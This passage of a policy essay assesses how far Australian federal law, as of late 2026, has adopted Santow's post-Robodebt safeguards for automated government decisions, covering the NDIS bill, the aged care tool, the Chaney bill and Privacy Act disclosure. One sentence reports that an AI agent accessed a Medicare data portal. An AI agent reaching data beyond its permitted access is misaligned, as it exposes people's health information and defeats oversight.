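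The 2025 submission gives later examples of similar failures. The Tax Office sent up to 200,000 form letters about old tax debts without explaining how or why the debts had arisen. Many were older than the five years for which people have to keep records, which made them very hard to contest. The office later apologised. In another case, refugees lost a last-resort welfare payment because an automated system used their visas' original expiry dates, although the visas legally continued while renewals were pending. Some could not afford food or medicine. Services Australia made the refugees reapply even after it had found the mistake.

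Sacher and Santow propose two new legal protections. First, people should not be held responsible for an error that an ADM system materially caused, including one that arose from an official's use of the system. The same would apply if the government gave someone incorrect information and the person confirmed or relied on it. Second, agencies would have to tell people when an error had affected a decision about them. In 2023, the Ombudsman found that system errors had affected up to 47,488 child support assessments. Services Australia at first planned to notify only two thirds of the people affected and to review other assessments on request, which people who didn't know about the error were unlikely to make.

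The protection from responsibility needs a clearer limit. It would cover a false debt, but the authors do not say whether someone could keep a real overpayment caused by a computer error. The sums could be large. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit of the system that calculates age pensions, which estimated overpayments of $3.67 billion and underpayments of $1.33 billion between July 2021 and June 2024. Santow's 2021 comments about old, small overpayments suggest some sympathy for letting people keep them, but the age and size of an overpayment are separate considerations from who caused it.

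The newer proposal on merits review would not give people more rights simply because a computer made the decision. It is also weaker, because it would only require the government to assess whether the law needed to change. For the NDIS, Brennan and colleagues returned to a firm demand that a tribunal be able to review an automated decision wherever it could have reviewed a human one. They pointed out that 73 per cent of NDIS cases before the tribunal in 2024–25 ended with a changed decision. People who appeal are not a random sample, so this is weak evidence of how often the agency is wrong overall, but it shows that review mattered to those who used it.

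### Was Robodebt an AI failure?

Anton van den Hengel, who directs the Centre for Augmented Reasoning at the University of Adelaide, told LSJ that Robodebt had nothing to do with machine learning: "It was just computers." In his view, automation amplifies human decisions, and here it amplified a very bad one. He worried that blaming AI would keep governments from using it where it could help, such as in working out which housing or education support would most benefit someone. In a press release from the Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023), he asked whether we should ban kitchen knives because someone attacks a person with one. The University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021) similarly blames "bureaucratic bastardry" and a pursuit of revenue with no basis in law.

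They are right about the technology and largely right about the cause. Santow's side has sometimes been imprecise about the technology. Brookes's account of the 2021 webinar presents Robodebt as an example of "AI or algorithm-based technology", and HTI's 2023 lesson on transparency refers only to AI. The 2025 submission is more careful, since it covers simple rule-based systems and starts from the principle that administrative law applies whatever method an agency uses. Paul Miller, the New South Wales Ombudsman, likewise said in 2021 that the requirements of lawfulness, reasonableness and fair treatment "don't go away when machines are being used".

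This reply answers the objection for the general duties. If a debt is unlawful whether a clerk or a computer calculates it, it makes no difference that Robodebt used no AI. But the reply also means that Robodebt gives Santow little support for rules specific to AI. The conditions in Recommendation 8, such as showing that a system's outputs do not drift over time, would not have applied to Robodebt, and averaging would have met that one anyway.

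Van den Hengel's further claim that "AI wouldn't have made that decision" is harder to accept. A machine-learning system might have guessed who had a steady job better than averaging did, but a debt based on its guess would have had much the same legal defect as one based on the average. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) seek an institutional remedy through a strong culture of ethics and systems of accountability.

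### Testing the safeguards against the scheme

Independent approval before launch is the safeguard most likely to have stopped Robodebt. Reviewers who saw the 2014 legal advice, or the department's finding that averaging nearly always gave the wrong figure, could hardly have approved it. But the government already had both documents, so a duty to get legal advice or test for accuracy would not have been enough. The reviewers would have needed the power to refuse approval. They would also have needed a right to see the relevant documents, since officials at first withheld the legal advice from the Ombudsman.

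A statutory rule explicitly requiring the agency to prove the debt might also have stopped the scheme. Existing law already required evidence of fortnightly income, so the main advantage of an explicit rule would have been that it was harder to misread.

Consultation, explanations to recipients and published business rules would probably all have exposed the problem sooner, but the department could have listened to the objections and gone ahead anyway. According to Sacher and Santow, legal services told the Royal Commission that they had depended on freedom of information requests to find out how debts were calculated. Agencies regularly refused the requests, and what they released was often incomprehensible. With better information, someone might have brought a case like Amato's as early as 2017. But publicity alone would not have been enough, since averaging continued for 19 months after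 Carney's public criticism in April 2018.

The ban on automating discretion would not have stopped Robodebt, because what someone earned is a question of fact. In an article published in June by UTS (2026), Santow and Sacher wrote that automating simple, non-discretionary decisions would be less worrying, and compared it to using a calculator for a complicated sum. Robodebt was this kind of calculation. Discretion is therefore a poor guide to which decisions are safe to automate, unless someone has also checked that the calculation answers the legal question.

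Human oversight already existed but failed because the staff involved were applying the same unlawful method. Limits on keeping data failed too. According to the 2025 submission, Human Services stopped destroying its matched tax data in 2012, contrary to the data-matching protocols then in force, and officials came to see the old records as "gold mines" of potential debts. Following the protocols would have made it harder to pursue older debts.

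Merits review failed partly because so few people used it. Sacher and Santow cite a rate of five tribunal reviews for every 10,000 Robodebts, which would be about 235 for the 470,000 debts the government refunded. They suggest better funding for legal aid, and want the new tribunal to report automation cases to the Administrative Review Council, which can look at problems across government. These steps would make a pattern easier to see but would not oblige the agency to act on it.

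The proposed duty to notify people of errors might do that. If the tribunal's ruling of March 2017 had counted as the discovery of an error, the department would have had to tell everyone whose debt was based on averaging. But the department would probably have denied that there was an error, and the proposal does not specify who decides whether one has occurred.

Sacher and Santow also want more powers and resources for oversight bodies. This would help only if investigators checked what departments told them, which the Ombudsman did not do thoroughly enough in 2017. Carney, a former tribunal member, judges in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that recent and planned reforms protect individual rights better and have "promising, if untested, potential" against systemic harm, but do little about its deeper structural causes.

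## How far Australian federal law has adopted his proposals

Santow sent the Final Report to the federal government in March 2021, and two years later the government had still not formally responded. It made its later commitments on automation in response to the Royal Commission instead. In November 2023 it accepted both of Holmes's recommendations on automated decision-making, which committed it only to "consider" a legal framework and a monitoring body.

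### Three years of preparation

The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on government automation from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. Sixteen months later, Brennan and colleagues complained that the department had published no report or recommendations and had said nothing more on the subject. This was slightly unfair, because in April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) had told a Senate committee on AI that the department was developing "a consistent legislative framework" for automation in government services, with safeguards and transparency requirements. The framework would be technology-neutral, so it could cover fixed-rule systems like Robodebt as well as machine learning. In this respect it would improve on the Final Report, whose proposals applied only when AI was involved.

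The next announcement came on 20 July 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The official text, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, gives the Attorney-General the job of producing a framework to "better regulate" how federal agencies automate decisions, but no longer describes it as "legislative". The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* reported that Industry Minister Tim Ayres spoke of a clear code of practice for the whole public service. Unlike an Act, which a court can enforce, a code may have no legal force. The ADM+S Centre, which researches automated decision-making, pointed out that the Royal Commission had recommended such regulation three years earlier. In September a spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said the department was still consulting,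 so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable".

Meanwhile, Parliament has kept authorising automation one Act at a time. Brennan and colleagues cite a count of 46 such provisions by 2024, many of them without any safeguards. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, has tried to make new ones more uniform. Under its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), an Act should usually treat a computer's decision as the decision of a named office-holder, such as the minister or the head of the department. This avoids the problem in *Pintarich* and makes someone answerable for the result. The office's earlier guidance (2025) describes it as good practice to require that people be notified when a computer makes a decision about them. It also notes that parliamentary scrutiny committees generally expect the Act itself to identify which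 decisions an agency may automate. Much of this guidance is consistent with Santow's proposals, but Parliament can pass a bill that ignores it.

### Automated discretion in the NDIS

The 2026 NDIS bill departed from that guidance. As introduced, it let the head of the scheme's agency use computer programs even for decisions that involved exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. The minister could also extend automation to further decisions by legislative instrument (law made by a minister under an Act), although the scrutiny committees prefer Parliament to decide on such extensions itself.

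Important NDIS decisions had been open to internal review by a more senior officer. In their June article for UTS, Santow and Sacher wrote that the bill removed this review for automated decisions and let the agency's chief executive intervene at will. They noted that ministers and officials use similar override powers in immigration only in highly exceptional cases. The bill did include some notice and transparency duties, which Brennan and colleagues considered minor.

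Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and it received Royal Assent the next day. In *Robodebt encore?*, a hostile account, Weisenberger (2026) describes it as removing the right of appeal. HTI's narrower criticism was that the original text placed hidden limits on internal and external review.

The NDIS bill shows a limit of Santow's first principle, lawfulness. Robodebt was unlawful because no Act allowed the department to raise debts based on averaged income. When Parliament expressly authorises a computer to exercise a discretion, the agency has legal authority, and a test of lawfulness does not stop it. Protection then has to come from his other demands, above all the limit on automating discretion and the right to a real review.

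### The aged care tool

The federal aged care system shows what can happen without those protections. Since July 2024 the health department has used a program, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to work out funding packages for older people. A human assessor examines the person and enters the findings, and the program determines the result. The independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) writes in her policy paper *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* that when someone objected, the review could take up to 90 days. The reviewer could not change the outcome, only assess the person again and enter the new answers into the same program.

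Suppose the program gives too little weight to help needed at night. The assessor records the need correctly, but the program sets the funding too low. The reviewer confirms that the record was correct, runs the program again and gets the same figure. Nobody has been able to ask whether the weighting is right. During Robodebt, the tribunal could at least replace the department's decision with its own.

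By March 2026 people had made 834 requests for review, and demand for help from advocates had risen by half since the tool was introduced. These figures don't give an error rate, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the tool worth investigating. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), Chaney told Parliament that older Australians were losing support even as their condition declined. After what Chaney called a Senate revolt, the government allowed staff to override results, but only those that are "clearly incorrect". An assessor who merely thinks a different package would suit the person better must still accept the one the tool selected.

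### The Chaney bill

On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, which another independent, Monique Ryan, seconded. The bill would apply to significant administrative action by federal bodies and would regulate automation that other Acts authorise, without creating any new power to automate. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page with a machine-written summary, lists its main provisions:

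- a ban on unlawful automation and, with exceptions, on automating discretionary judgments
- a risk assessment before an agency automates
- notice and a meaningful explanation for the people affected
- human power to override high-risk systems, with existing avenues of review preserved
- a public register of systems, and powers for the Ombudsman to review and audit them.

This is close to what Santow has asked for. Kate Chaney MP's policy paper proposes the same two explanations he does: plain-English reasons for everyone and a technical account on request. However, her launch statement, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), credits consultation with legal experts, advocates and constituents, and names neither Santow nor HTI.

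The paper goes further than he does on publication. It proposes that agencies publish each system's weights and the results of tests before launch, with narrow exceptions for commercial secrets and for details that would help people game the system. This was one of its less popular ideas. Of the 761 people in Chaney's Perth electorate who answered a survey, nearly 65 per cent supported it, while nearly 85 per cent supported telling people that a computer was involved. People who answer an MP's survey on automation probably care more about it than most, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

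Of the bill's measures, the override power would most help someone in the aged care system. Preserving existing avenues of review would not help them much, since the existing review sends them back to the same program. The bill also shares a weakness with any framework Act, because a later Parliament can exempt a scheme from it. A government in a hurry to save money might ask for such an exemption.

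OPAX records that the bill's second reading stage opened on the day it was introduced, and records no vote. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), a summary of a press report, the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards. Labor has a majority in the House, so the bill is very unlikely to pass without Labor's support.

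### What the Privacy Act will require

One new federal rule does have a start date. From 10 December 2026, bodies covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The Act binds federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million and some others, so the duty falls on large insurers as well as on Services Australia. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), published by the federal privacy regulator, explains that it applies when three conditions are met:

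- the body has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it
- one could reasonably expect the decision to have a significant effect on a person's rights or interests
- the program uses personal information about that person.

The privacy policy must then state what kinds of personal information the programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone, and what kinds they contribute to substantially and directly. The duty covers simple rule-based programs as well as generative AI, favourable decisions as well as harmful ones, and failures to decide.

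But a privacy policy describes kinds of decisions to the general public. The notice Santow has in mind accompanies an individual decision and tells the person affected how to challenge it. Someone who receives a debt letter and has only the privacy policy to rely on must suspect that a computer was involved, find the policy, and work out whether their debt falls into one of its categories. The regulator acknowledges in its paper that the duty includes no obligation to notify anyone and no right to contest a decision or request information about it. Western Australia has gone further. Since 1 July 2026, bodies regulated by its new privacy law have had to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they used the automation, and let people ask for human intervention.

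Under the federal rule, the Department of Human Services could have accurately written that it used income and tax records in a program that calculated welfare debts, without disclosing that the program divided annual income by 26.

Agencies' record on an older duty also makes compliance doubtful. Those subject to the Freedom of Information Act must already publish information about how they make decisions. In October 2025 the regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so, two appeared to do so without disclosing it, and the regulator could not tell whether the other 17 did. Some of the 17 may not automate anything, though outsiders should be able to tell. The press summary on Chaney's website therefore overstates the finding by counting all 23 as users of automation.

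A 2022 review of the Privacy Act proposed a stronger right, which would let people request meaningful information about how a body makes substantially automated decisions. The government is considering this proposal as part of its work on the ADM framework. The main measures announced in the Australian Government's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) do not include it, but they do include a stricter standard of consent and a right to have large platforms erase personal information.

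### Comparing the law with Santow's demands

Some of the gaps look smaller if one counts the government's internal AI policy, updated in December 2025. It requires agencies to assess the impact of AI systems, keep an internal register of them and name responsible officials. But the policy is not an Act, and it would not have covered Robodebt because it doesn't apply to automation without AI. According to Chaney's paper, most of the automation government uses is of that kind.

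| Santow's demand | Federal law, December 2026 | Government's plans | Chaney bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Required for any decision; many separate Acts authorise automation | More consistent provisions across Acts | Bans unlawful automation |
| Prior assessment | No general duty in legislation | Safeguards, without details | Risk assessment |
| Notice | General statement in privacy policies from 10 December | Transparency requirements, without details | Notice to the affected person |
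| Reasons | Existing rights to reasons; no general right to a technical explanation | Considering a right to meaningful information | Meaningful explanation |
| Limits on automating discretion | No general limit | No specific commitment | General ban with exceptions |
| Review | Existing routes, weaker in some schemes | No specific commitment | Existing routes, plus human override if high-risk |
| Public register | None | No specific commitment | Yes |
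| Independent oversight | Ombudsman's general powers | Accepted the recommendation to consider a monitoring body | Ombudsman reviews and audits systems |

Federal law has adopted very little of what Santow proposed. It does meet his proposals on legal authority and ordinary reasons for decisions, but mostly through rules that existed before he wrote and did not stop Robodebt. The law has moved further from his proposals on discretion.

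Oversight might still change. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the government proposed the regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal. The Final Report had proposed an AI Safety Commissioner to audit government systems, but a regulator concerned only with AI would have had no reason to examine income averaging.

### Carney on structural causes

Carney accepts that people again have adequate ways to get an automated decision corrected, but thinks the main problem remains. Australia relies more on merits review than on the courts or on public hearings before a rule takes effect, but all three have failed in welfare automation cases around the world. Carney cites Maarten Bouwmeester, who attributes such failures partly to political pressure for stricter conditions on welfare, politicians' lack of interest in examining algorithms, and a shortage of legal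 aid. A right of appeal does not address the first two causes.

This implies that notice, reasons and review can't be the core of a response to Robodebt. Santow can partly answer this, because the 2025 submission also proposed controls on whole systems, such as independent approval before launch and a duty to tell everyone affected by an error. Brennan and colleagues likewise argue that a framework would make agencies consider harm and lawfulness before adopting a system, whereas at present they may adopt one first and then ask Parliament to authorise it.

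Carney is sceptical of this remedy too. He argues that risk-based frameworks rest on a misreading of welfare and that front-end preventive measures are problematic for mass decisions in human services. He favours unqualified transparency about algorithms and raises the possibility of new regulatory bodies to oversee automation proactively. His position overlaps with Santow's on oversight, and Santow could adopt fuller transparency without giving up any other part of his own position.

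The political part of the criticism is harder to answer. The government introduced the NDIS bill to control costs, and Parliament passed it despite HTI's objections. An independent body with the power to refuse approval would make a bad scheme harder to launch because ministers would have to overrule it openly, but they could still do so.

### Boughey on generative AI

Generative AI creates a different difficulty because Santow's approach depends on courts, tribunals and complaints-handling bodies. The public law scholar Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that large language models have drastically increased the workload of many of these institutions. If a chatbot can produce a long appeal in a minute, a tribunal may take much longer to reach the people with strong cases, and a right of review is less useful to someone who needs care now.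 One of Chaney's constituents had a similar worry and wanted some way to filter appeals so that they would not overload the system.

The increase is partly good from Santow's point of view. Hardly anyone took a Robodebt to the tribunal, and a tool that helps people write a competent application could help some of those who used to give up to apply. But the increase also strengthens the case for correcting errors across a whole system, because an agency that recalculates every affected payment prevents thousands of separate appeals to the tribunal. Review bodies would also need more money, which Sacher and Santow had already requested for oversight bodies.

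Boughey also mentions the concern about "cognitive surrender" among students, who may not develop research and critical thinking skills when a language model does their assignments. Officials could have the same problem. A reviewer who has always let a program assess disability may not know what a good assessment looks like, and human oversight would then be nominal. In its NDIS submission, HTI proposes training staff in both the technology and the underlying law. That would help, though officials probably also need to keep making some of these decisions without the program to stay good at them.
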